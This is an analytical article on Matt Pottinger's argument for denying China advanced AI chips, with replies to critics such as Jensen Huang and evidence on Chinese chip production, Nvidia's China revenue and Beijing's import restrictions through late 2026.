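# Critics of Matt Pottinger's case for denying China advanced AI chips, and his replies

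## Pottinger's case for withholding AI chips from China

Matt Pottinger was US deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, in Donald Trump's first administration. He now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, is a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and runs Garnaut Global, a geopolitical research company. He is a prominent advocate of technology denial towards China, which means using export controls to keep a rival from buying, making or renting a technology. An export control is a government rule that bans selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. In this case the technology is the AI chip, a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The leading designer is Nvidia, an American company.

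### The argument

Pottinger set out his case most fully before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, one day after the Trump administration released a rule that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. His written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), begins by listing what AI leadership requires: good engineers, plenty of data, cheap electricity, applications people want to use, and powerful computers. He concedes most of these to China, but not compute, the total computing power available for AI. The United States and its friends control the supply because Nvidia and its American rival AMD design the best chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the chips and their components.

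A country's computing power depends on how many chips it has and how good they are, and Pottinger argues that China falls short on both. For quality, he relies on Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy. McGuire estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. For quantity, Pottinger uses figures from *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (Buchanan and Pottinger, 2025), a New York Times essay he wrote with Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's White House adviser on AI. The essay cites Trump administration officials who had testified that China would make just 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with more than ten million far better ones from the democratic world. Buchanan and Pottinger put China's output of computing power at 1% to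 3% of what US companies will produce. Even if China produced three times as much as they assume, its output would still be less than a tenth of the US companies' total.

Pottinger also quotes Chinese developers. At a summit at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, because of the compute gap. Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck. People who run AI laboratories have a reason to complain about chip supply, because they want more chips. But other evidence supports their account. Jon Finer, Pottinger's successor under Biden, testified beside him, and recalls in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) that US technology restrictions gradually joined Taiwan at the top of Chinese officials' list of grievances.

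Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. Pottinger takes this as a sign of desperation. Spending on this scale may mean that China is far behind, but it may also mean that China is on its way to catching up, which is how critics of the controls interpret it.

Pottinger names ten military uses for AI chips, among them nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and biological warfare, and likens selling China H200s to selling it the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. He also argues that subsidised Chinese firms would use the chips to compete with American AI developers and cloud providers, putting hundreds of billions of dollars of US investment at risk. He does not estimate how much compute any of the military uses needs. At a different House hearing on the same day, Michael Kratsios, the White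 House science and technology director, replied to a question about nuclear weapon design and military logistics that "the Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*.

Kratsios has a point about calculations of fixed size, because once an army has enough chips for the job, more of them add little. His argument is much weaker for training, which builds an AI model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users, because extra chips make it possible to build a better model or run more copies of it. Pottinger's argument is therefore most persuasive about large AI companies, and it applies to the military to the extent that those companies work for the armed forces. Buchanan and Pottinger point to reports that the White House itself had concluded that Alibaba gives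 the Chinese military technical support, which Alibaba denies.

The last step in Pottinger's argument is that if the American lead rests on chips, selling them to China gives up that lead. The H200 is the test case. It is about six times as powerful as the H20, the chip that Nvidia weakened to meet US rules for China. Huawei does not expect to match the H200 before the end of 2027, so by that timetable a Chinese company that received one in January 2026 would be almost two years ahead of what it could buy at home. In reply to the argument that such sales would keep China dependent on American products, Pottinger says that Beijing treats imports as a stopgap.

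He makes three demands. Congress should reverse the decision to sell advanced chips and put limits into law so that no administration can repeat it. The government should close the routes by which China makes, buys or rents computing power. And Washington should press the Netherlands and Japan to "level up" their controls to the American standard, because Dutch and Japanese firms can still sell China lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and can service equipment in Chinese factories in ways that American firms cannot. Pottinger does support some chip exports. In *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025), he and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, wrote that selling advanced chips to allies makes sense. He is also happy to let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place.

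People can support the controls without sharing Pottinger's whole outlook. Finer also wants Congress to protect and strengthen them and to refuse to trade them away in tariff negotiations, but he says he is not calling for "zero-sum competition" or for cutting economic ties across the board.

### How the controls work

A chip control is mostly a licensing rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets a technical threshold, and a seller needs a licence to send a chip above that threshold to certain countries, customers or uses. Officials almost always refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but may approve those that meet the conditions under case-by-case review. A government can therefore open a market by changing the review standard, without taking any chip off the controlled list. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States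 also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is how it can control chips made in Taiwan.

Controls on chipmaking equipment use the same kind of licence as chip controls, but they limit what China will be able to build for itself some years from now rather than the compute it can buy today. They therefore directly affect indigenisation, China's effort to replace foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with its own. Because the machines need parts and skilled maintenance long after they are sold, restricting servicing also gives some control over equipment that China already owns.

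Controls on chipmaking equipment need more help from allies than controls on chips do. American companies design and sell nearly all AI chips, as Finer notes, so Washington can do a good deal to restrict them by itself. American, Dutch and Japanese companies together dominate the equipment market, so a ban that binds only American firms leaves China with other suppliers. One can consistently favour one kind of control and oppose the other.

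### The rules from 2018 to November 2026

In 2018 the first Trump administration cut off key Chinese companies from the most advanced chipmaking machines, and in 2020 it banned the sale of advanced chips to Huawei. The Biden administration extended the restrictions to China as a whole in October 2022, with controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and BIS has widened these controls intermittently since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The new Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

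In April 2025 Trump tightened the controls by banning exports of the H20 to China. He lifted the ban that summer, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed for its removal. Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China. Pottinger and Tobin responded to the reversal in their Free Press article. They argued that the H20 was not harmless, because it had been instrumental in the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with in January 2025.

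In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200 as well, for a 25% charge. The rule of 13 January 2026 put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sellers who met its conditions. A US laboratory must test the chips, and exports to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. On 14 January, the day of Pottinger's testimony, Trump signed a proclamation to collect the charge through a 25% tariff on such chips as they pass through the United States on their way abroad. Kratsios stressed that Nvidia's better chips, the Blackwell line and the coming Rubin series, would stay off limits. The Star reported that in the same week Chinese customs authorities were telling agents that H200s could not enter the country.

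By 11 May 2026, BIS had nonetheless licensed the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved number is more than four times the yearly Chinese output that Buchanan and Pottinger had cited, and the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. But Nvidia describes its H200 shipments as limited, and said in November that it had stopped them, so the policy that Pottinger attacked in January seems to have put fewer chips into China than it allowed.

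Chinese companies could also get compute by renting it. A firm in China can run its models over the internet on chips in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text.

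Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power that BIS adds up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, which is a small cluster for a company that trains large models. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster also describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on. The requirement excludes companies headquartered in the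 US. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### The position in December 2026

The November rule came amid a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. Huang briefly lost his job over the scandal. The administration has since sent mixed signals about going further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access. Nine days later, in Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, promised tighter controls if it turned out that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and stricter procedures for selling the next generation.

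On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This partly meets Hassett's condition, though Hassett was referring to the most advanced chips and Huang to Nvidia chips in general. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

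Congress is closer to acting than the White House. In July lawmakers moved to put three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus for limits was growing (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package. As of 5 December the bills were not law.

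The bills would give Pottinger much of what he asked for in January, but they would leave a large gap by still allowing case-by-case licences to sell China the H200, the chip that prompted his testimony. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would have 30 days to block such a licence. The Act also covers remote access and would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though the administration already withholds those. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track chips after export, by location or by inventory. The MATCH Act comes closest to meeting his demand about allies. It would restrict sales and servicing of machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement that companies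 like ASML get American permission to maintain restricted machines in China.

Critics object to this programme on different grounds, and only some of them address Pottinger himself. Huang and Lutnick have argued that withholding chips speeds up China's own chip industry, while selling them keeps Chinese developers on American technology; their remarks do not mention him. Nvidia also leads those who object that controls reduce American companies' sales and influence. Its allies in Congress include Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, who welcomed the H200 decision as a way for the United States to remain the world's standard. The objection that denying China technology makes it harder for the two countries to talk about the risks of AI comes mainly from scholars and former officials. Pottinger's named critics are closest to this group. In a 2024 exchange in Foreign Affairs, several of them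 attacked his call for victory over Beijing. Some of those critics support chip controls, including defenders of managed competition, the Biden administration's policy of competing hard with China while using diplomacy to limit the risk of conflict.

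## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Jensen Huang's main objection to the controls is that they backfire. In Taipei in May 2025, he called them a failure and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, as Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025) reports. He argued this at length in Dwarkesh Patel's April 2026 podcast interview, *Jensen Huang*. Pottinger has answered Huang by name.

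### Huang's case for selling

Huang says Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia's chips because they are better and easier to program. If Washington bans those chips, he argues, the companies have to buy from Huawei. Huawei then has guaranteed buyers in the world's second-largest computing market, which gives it the scale to improve, and Chinese engineers spend their time making its chips usable instead of Nvidia's. As evidence, Huang pointed to Huawei's record year and the number of Chinese chip companies that had gone public.

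On this view, sales would keep those engineers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which makes it hard for developers to move to other companies' chips. Huang says half of all AI developers are in China. Many of them build open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Someone in India or the Middle East who downloads one of these models has a reason to buy the chips its developers tuned it for, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's. This is why Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek launched a model on Huawei first.

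Patel objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang replied that people can easily switch cars but find it very hard to leave a computing platform. Patel also thought Huang contradicted himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete and that China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang said both could be true because a buyer who cannot get the better chip will settle for the worse one.

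That explains why a ban raises Huawei's sales. Huang's view that it would not hurt China rests on a separate claim, that China already has enough compute. Its factories can make chips at 7 nanometres, a manufacturing process several generations old, and he considers these chips roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper line, which companies used to train most of today's models. He argues that cheap electricity lets China link together as many of them as it needs.

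Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the argument more bluntly. Pottinger and Tobin quote him in The Free Press as wanting to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". This assumes more than Huang's argument, which requires Nvidia to win some customers it would otherwise lose. Lutnick's plan would work only if the Chinese government let its AI industry become dependent on a rival.

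### How much is a temporary lead worth?

Even if the controls hold China back for a while, the delay may not justify them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a February commentary that does not mention Pottinger, says this depends on how soon companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. If it is only a few years away and requires the best chips, delaying China by those few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. Otherwise, the controls shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market while Chinese chips take their place. The commentary concluded that AI progress had stalled, so loosening the controls made sense.

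Its reasoning about timing is sound, but its view of AI progress soon became outdated. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic gave American companies early access so they could fix the flaws. As Patel argued to Huang, even a few months' lead is useful here, because a rival with more compute might have built the model first or run far more copies of it. A temporary lead can therefore be valuable without superintelligence. But the downside that Brookings describes remains, and its size depends on whether the controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers.

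### Pottinger's replies

Pottinger denies that selling chips to China would weaken its determination to make its own. He and Tobin say that Beijing has pursued technological self-reliance since the founding of the People's Republic, and that China produced its first transistor in 1956. China also kept spending when American chips were available. It set aside nearly $70 billion in December 2025, after Trump had allowed H20 sales and in the same month that he announced H200 sales. Pottinger says that China has already spent at least four times what Congress appropriated for American chipmaking in the 2022 CHIPS Act. This is true only if the nearly $70 billion counts as spent. The Act provided about $53 billion, and his estimate of $145 billion for the years since 2014 is less than three times that amount.

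He also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told state media on 8 January 2026 that the purpose of importing technology is "to catch up better". Wei represents companies that compete with Nvidia, so he would probably say this whatever the government planned, but Beijing's conduct later in 2026 was consistent with his statement.

Both sides use the telecoms industry as a precedent. Pottinger and Tobin say that the North American equipment makers Nortel and Lucent committed heavily to China, where Huawei and others absorbed their expertise and then displaced them. Huang says that policies like the chip controls drove American telecoms companies out of most of the world. The timing counts against Huang's claim, because Lucent merged with a French rival in 2006 and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, years before Washington restricted sales to Huawei.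 But the telecoms crash of 2001 also badly hurt both companies, so they are weak evidence for Pottinger too.

Pottinger's remaining reply is that Chinese AI developers themselves say chips are their main constraint. Besides the developers from Alibaba and Tencent, he quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, who said in January that the gap with the United States might be widening. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. These statements are good evidence that the controls hold back China's AI companies today, but they don't refute Huang's claim that the same shortage is making Huawei stronger in the long run.

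### Effort and output

The controls may have made China try harder without making it produce more. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws this distinction in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He told a Senate subcommittee that the controls clearly did increase China's effort. The turning point was April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The central government then directed local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from YMTC's operations.

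Huang is right on this point, and Pottinger's history going back to 1956 does not refute him. But YMTC acted before any significant American controls applied to it, because it feared future ones. A company with that fear has little reason to stop when Washington lifts a ban, especially after Washington banned the H20 in April and allowed it again by the summer.

The evidence on output is less favourable to Huang. Allen cites a 2024 review by the equity research firm Bernstein Research of China's progress towards self-sufficiency in each part of the chip industry. He says the rate of progress depended on how complex the technology and its market were, not on how strictly the United States controlled it. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any export controls. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips, has found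 the chip equipment much harder.

Huawei's history suggests that the controls set it back. In 2019, a year before Nvidia, it began selling an AI chip made with a 7-nanometre process. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip, but in 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. Allen does not claim to know what would have happened without the controls, and says they have both helped and hindered Chinese firms at different times. But without them, Huawei could have kept using the same factories as Nvidia.

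### Why the reply depends on chipmaking equipment

A ban on chips alone might well have the effect Huang describes. Huawei would gain customers and money, and its suppliers could spend the money on the world's best chipmaking machines. The equipment controls prevent this. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in April 2018. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits. The controls blocked the sale, and SMIC has been stuck at about 7 nanometres for years.

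The research group Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, and TSMC's best process to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, is an even tighter limit for now. The United States has controlled its export since December 2024. Even with extra demand for its chips, Huawei cannot use memory that China is unable to make or buy.

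Several supporters of the controls therefore think that equipment matters more than chips. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, calls equipment controls the most decisive leverage the United States has, and says they are working, but not well enough. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* asks whether the dispute over chip sales is a distraction, since Chinese factories could not sustain even their present output without foreign tools. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, complains that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms exporting from offshore. Pottinger's demand that allies "level up" is essential to his answer to Huang, because if China can get the machines, Huawei will make more chips for the customers that a chip ban sends it.

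### What China did when it could buy

If sales kept China dependent, Beijing should have welcomed them. Instead, when Trump allowed H20 sales in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia for questioning about the chip's "safety", according to Pottinger and Tobin. They were even stricter about the H200. No H200s had arrived by April 2026, three months after the American rule on their export took effect. Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress on 14 July that only a very small quantity had reached China or Hong Kong.

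Beijing relaxed slightly that month. Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training and was still committed to self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China grants case by case. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

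An H200 has more memory than Nvidia's older H100 but the same processing power. The chips that Beijing left in Hong Kong during a shortage therefore have about two-thirds as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

Beijing's control over imports is a serious problem for the addiction argument. Chinese developers may want CUDA, but their government decides whether they can have it, and it can guarantee Huawei customers by restricting imports, with or without an American ban. Beijing's limits also largely explain why so few of the licensed H200s reached the mainland. Feith suggests there may have been less principled motives for the limits as well. He says some officials may have been holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, or China may already have been getting better chips through smuggling, overseas purchases and remote access.

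Huang could answer that the test was unfair because, by the time of the offer, Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but it is an argument against having imposed the controls in 2022, and it gives little reason to think that lifting them now would restore China's dependence.

### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

The official 2025 estimate of 200,000 Chinese AI chips a year now looks much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, about half of them Ascend 950PRs. Huang overstated the figure when he told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in a year, and ChinaTalk thought he exaggerated most about Chinese manufacturing capacity.

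Much of this output relies on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million memory stacks before the controls on them took effect. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips still depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's compute output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

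The gap in quality is also growing. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as powerful on paper as the Ascend 950, and expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027. These figures are close to the fivefold and seventeenfold gaps that Pottinger takes from McGuire's paper for CFR, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The difference is smaller when price is considered: Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000.

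One rough way to combine quantity and quality is to multiply the number of Chinese chips by their performance relative to American ones, then divide by the 10 million chips a year that Buchanan and Pottinger expected from the democratic world.

| Chinese chips a year | Relative performance | Share of rival output |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (US officials, 2025) | 1/5 | 0.4% |
| 750,000 (Ascend 950PR only, 2026) | 1/5 | 1.5% |
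| 1.5 million (all Huawei AI chips, 2026) | 1/5 | 3% |
| 1.5 million | 1/17 | 0.9% |

So even if the officials are wrong about the number of chips by a factor of seven, China would still make only a small fraction of its rivals' compute. If the quality gap widened to seventeen times while output stayed at 1.5 million chips, China's share would fall below 1%. Epoch AI, using a more detailed model, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's.

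The illustration leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and differences in memory, networking and software. It also covers only a year's production, not the chips China has already bought, smuggled or rented. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. A national share also doesn't show what one company can do if it gathers enough chips in one place. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei makes many times that number. Huang is therefore right that China has enough compute to train strong models, though more would still help.

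Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. For comparison, Allen puts the world's largest AI cluster in March 2025 at more than 200,000 chips. Horinger's fourfold growth in just over a year shows that the controls have not stopped China from building. But the site appears to run on Ascend 910B and 910C chips, so some of that growth probably relied on foreign components that Huawei can no longer easily get.

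### Training and inference

Huawei is weakest in training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI says the company could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Other companies report more success. Brookings says that Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to accept higher costs when they cannot get them.

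Inference is easier for Huawei than training. It designed the 950PR mainly for the stage in which a model reads its input, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer, so the chip doesn't need scarce high-bandwidth memory. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each user. Caching reduced the work needed for most of the input. The figures cover only inference, so they do not show that DeepSeek can now train its models on Huawei's chips.

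Even so, this is the best evidence for Huang's argument. Epoch AI credits the controls with much of Huawei's disadvantage, but says they also push Chinese laboratories onto Ascend chips, where the laboratories find faults and Huawei uses what they learn to improve its software and its next designs. This is the process Huang fears, though Epoch thinks it has barely begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind CUDA. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel (2026) consider that software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, so other developers can now build on its work. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not yet tied itself to Huawei.

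## Do the controls harm American companies?

Nvidia loses a customer whenever a Chinese developer moves to Huawei. Critics of the controls say these losses also leave the company less money for research, because chip designers fund new products from sales of current ones. They add that Chinese suppliers gain customers at home whom they can later follow into other countries. Huang has complained for years that the controls will freeze American companies out of the Chinese market, as Fortune (2025) notes. His complaint is about the policy rather than Pottinger, but Pottinger has replied to it.

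### What Nvidia and AMD lost

The clearest loss followed the H20 ban of April 2025. That month Nvidia (2025) warned investors of charges of up to about $5.5 billion, and in May it reported a charge of $4.5 billion. This covered H20 inventory and purchase commitments that the company no longer had a use for, not lost sales. In the quarter when the ban took effect, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and could not ship a further $2.5 billion. Without the ban, H20 sales would have been $7.1 billion, or about 15% of the company's revenue for the quarter. AMD estimated that the restrictions would cost it $1.5 billion in 2025, equal to about 6% of its revenue the year before.

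Huang says Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to 50% by May 2025, and to zero by that October. On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, he valued the market at about $50 billion a year, according to a summary by the software firm VectorShift. The market shares are his own estimates, and Nvidia has kept selling products other than AI chips in China.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Sales linked to China | Share of total |
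|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion (H20) | 10% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $2.8 billion (all products billed to China) | 6% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | about $50 million (H20) | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (Hopper chips, including the H200) | 2% |

The table's rows do not all measure the same thing, and billing addresses are only a rough guide to where chips end up. In the July 2025 quarter, for example, Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to customers in Singapore but said it almost always shipped those products elsewhere. Still, the table shows how little Nvidia's growth has depended on China. Its revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026 was $58.8 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase larger than Huang's figure for the whole Chinese market in a year.

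If Nvidia had won half of that market, it would have added $25 billion, before the government's 25% charge, to the roughly $362 billion it earned in the four quarters to October 2026. Any company would want that increase of about 7%, but it is much harder to argue that Nvidia needs the money for research. In the latest quarter it spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. It could pay for more research without selling anything to China.

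The research argument is stronger for companies with less money to spare, such as AMD and the American makers of chipmaking equipment. A ban that binds only American equipment makers sends their orders to Dutch and Japanese competitors. Pottinger demands that allies adopt the same controls, which would remove that disadvantage but not the loss of Chinese sales.

Chinese chipmakers have few chips to export yet, which limits their ability to follow customers abroad. Kessler, the Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that most or all of Huawei's AI chips that year would go to companies inside China. Huawei has since made many more than he expected, but its output of computing power is still a few per cent of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers want more than it can supply. The danger Huang describes is therefore some years off, and how many years depends mostly on the equipment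 controls.

### Washington's losses and Beijing's

The American ban caused the losses of spring 2025, but it is harder to say who was responsible for the later ones. Trump allowed H20 sales again that summer, yet Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the three months to October. The company said the large orders it had hoped for never came because of geopolitical issues and a more competitive Chinese market.

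Much the same happened with the H200. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its latest quarter, then stopped the licensed shipments and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. Its earlier forecasts, for the quarter ending in April 2026 and the one ending in October, also assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China.

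The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. If Nvidia had sold them all in the quarter, it would have received no more than $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Either the reported number of chips is too high or many of them reached Hong Kong through buyers that Nvidia does not count as Chinese.

Nvidia can fairly reply that Washington still withholds its best products. The H200 is from an older generation, and on the November 2025 call the company complained that it could not ship anything more competitive. Chinese companies would probably buy Blackwell chips in large numbers if both governments let them. But the $50 billion figure depends on Beijing allowing the sales, not just Washington.

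### Nortel and Lucent

In The Free Press, Pottinger and Tobin also use the fall of Nortel and Lucent as a warning to any company that sells to China. If Nvidia would eventually suffer the same fate, its Chinese revenue was temporary and the controls cost it much less than Huang claims.

The telecoms crash of 2001 makes it hard to say how much China contributed to the two companies' decline. The comparison also fits Nvidia poorly. Western telecoms makers set up factories and laboratories in China, where local partners and engineers could learn their technology. Nvidia sells a finished chip, made by TSMC in Taiwan, and the buyer gets neither the design files nor TSMC's manufacturing process.

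Pottinger and Tobin suggest that Beijing could get the technology by pressuring Nvidia. They read its questioning of the company about the H20's safety as an attempt to make it reveal how the chip works. That is possible, but Beijing may also have been trying to frighten Chinese companies away from the H20.

The comparison with Nortel is more useful as a prediction that Beijing will not leave a foreign supplier in a market it wants for its own companies. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports that prediction better than Nortel's history does. Even so, a company that expects to be pushed out in ten years has a good commercial reason to keep selling until then. Pottinger therefore has to rely on the harm the chips do to other people to argue that it should not.

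### Do Chinese orders displace American ones?

Pottinger and Tobin argue that selling H20 chips to China harms American chip buyers. They wrote in August 2025 that demand for advanced AI chips was outpacing supply, so by making H20s Nvidia was "effectively choosing Chinese customers over American ones". Nvidia denied this in September, saying that H20 sales did not reduce its supply of other chips.

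Nvidia was right that selling the H20s already in its warehouses took no chips from other customers, since few American buyers wanted a weakened product. New production, however, needs factory time and memory that could go into other chips.

Supply was tight by November 2025, when Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reported record revenue of $57 billion. VectorShift's summary of the call says that cloud companies had sold out of computing power and that customers were fully using the Nvidia chips they had. It lists power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as constraints. Of these, only memory and foundry capacity limit how many chips Nvidia can make. A shortage of power or money limits how many chips its customers can use, and where power or money is the bottleneck, selling a chip to China does not deprive an American data centre of one.

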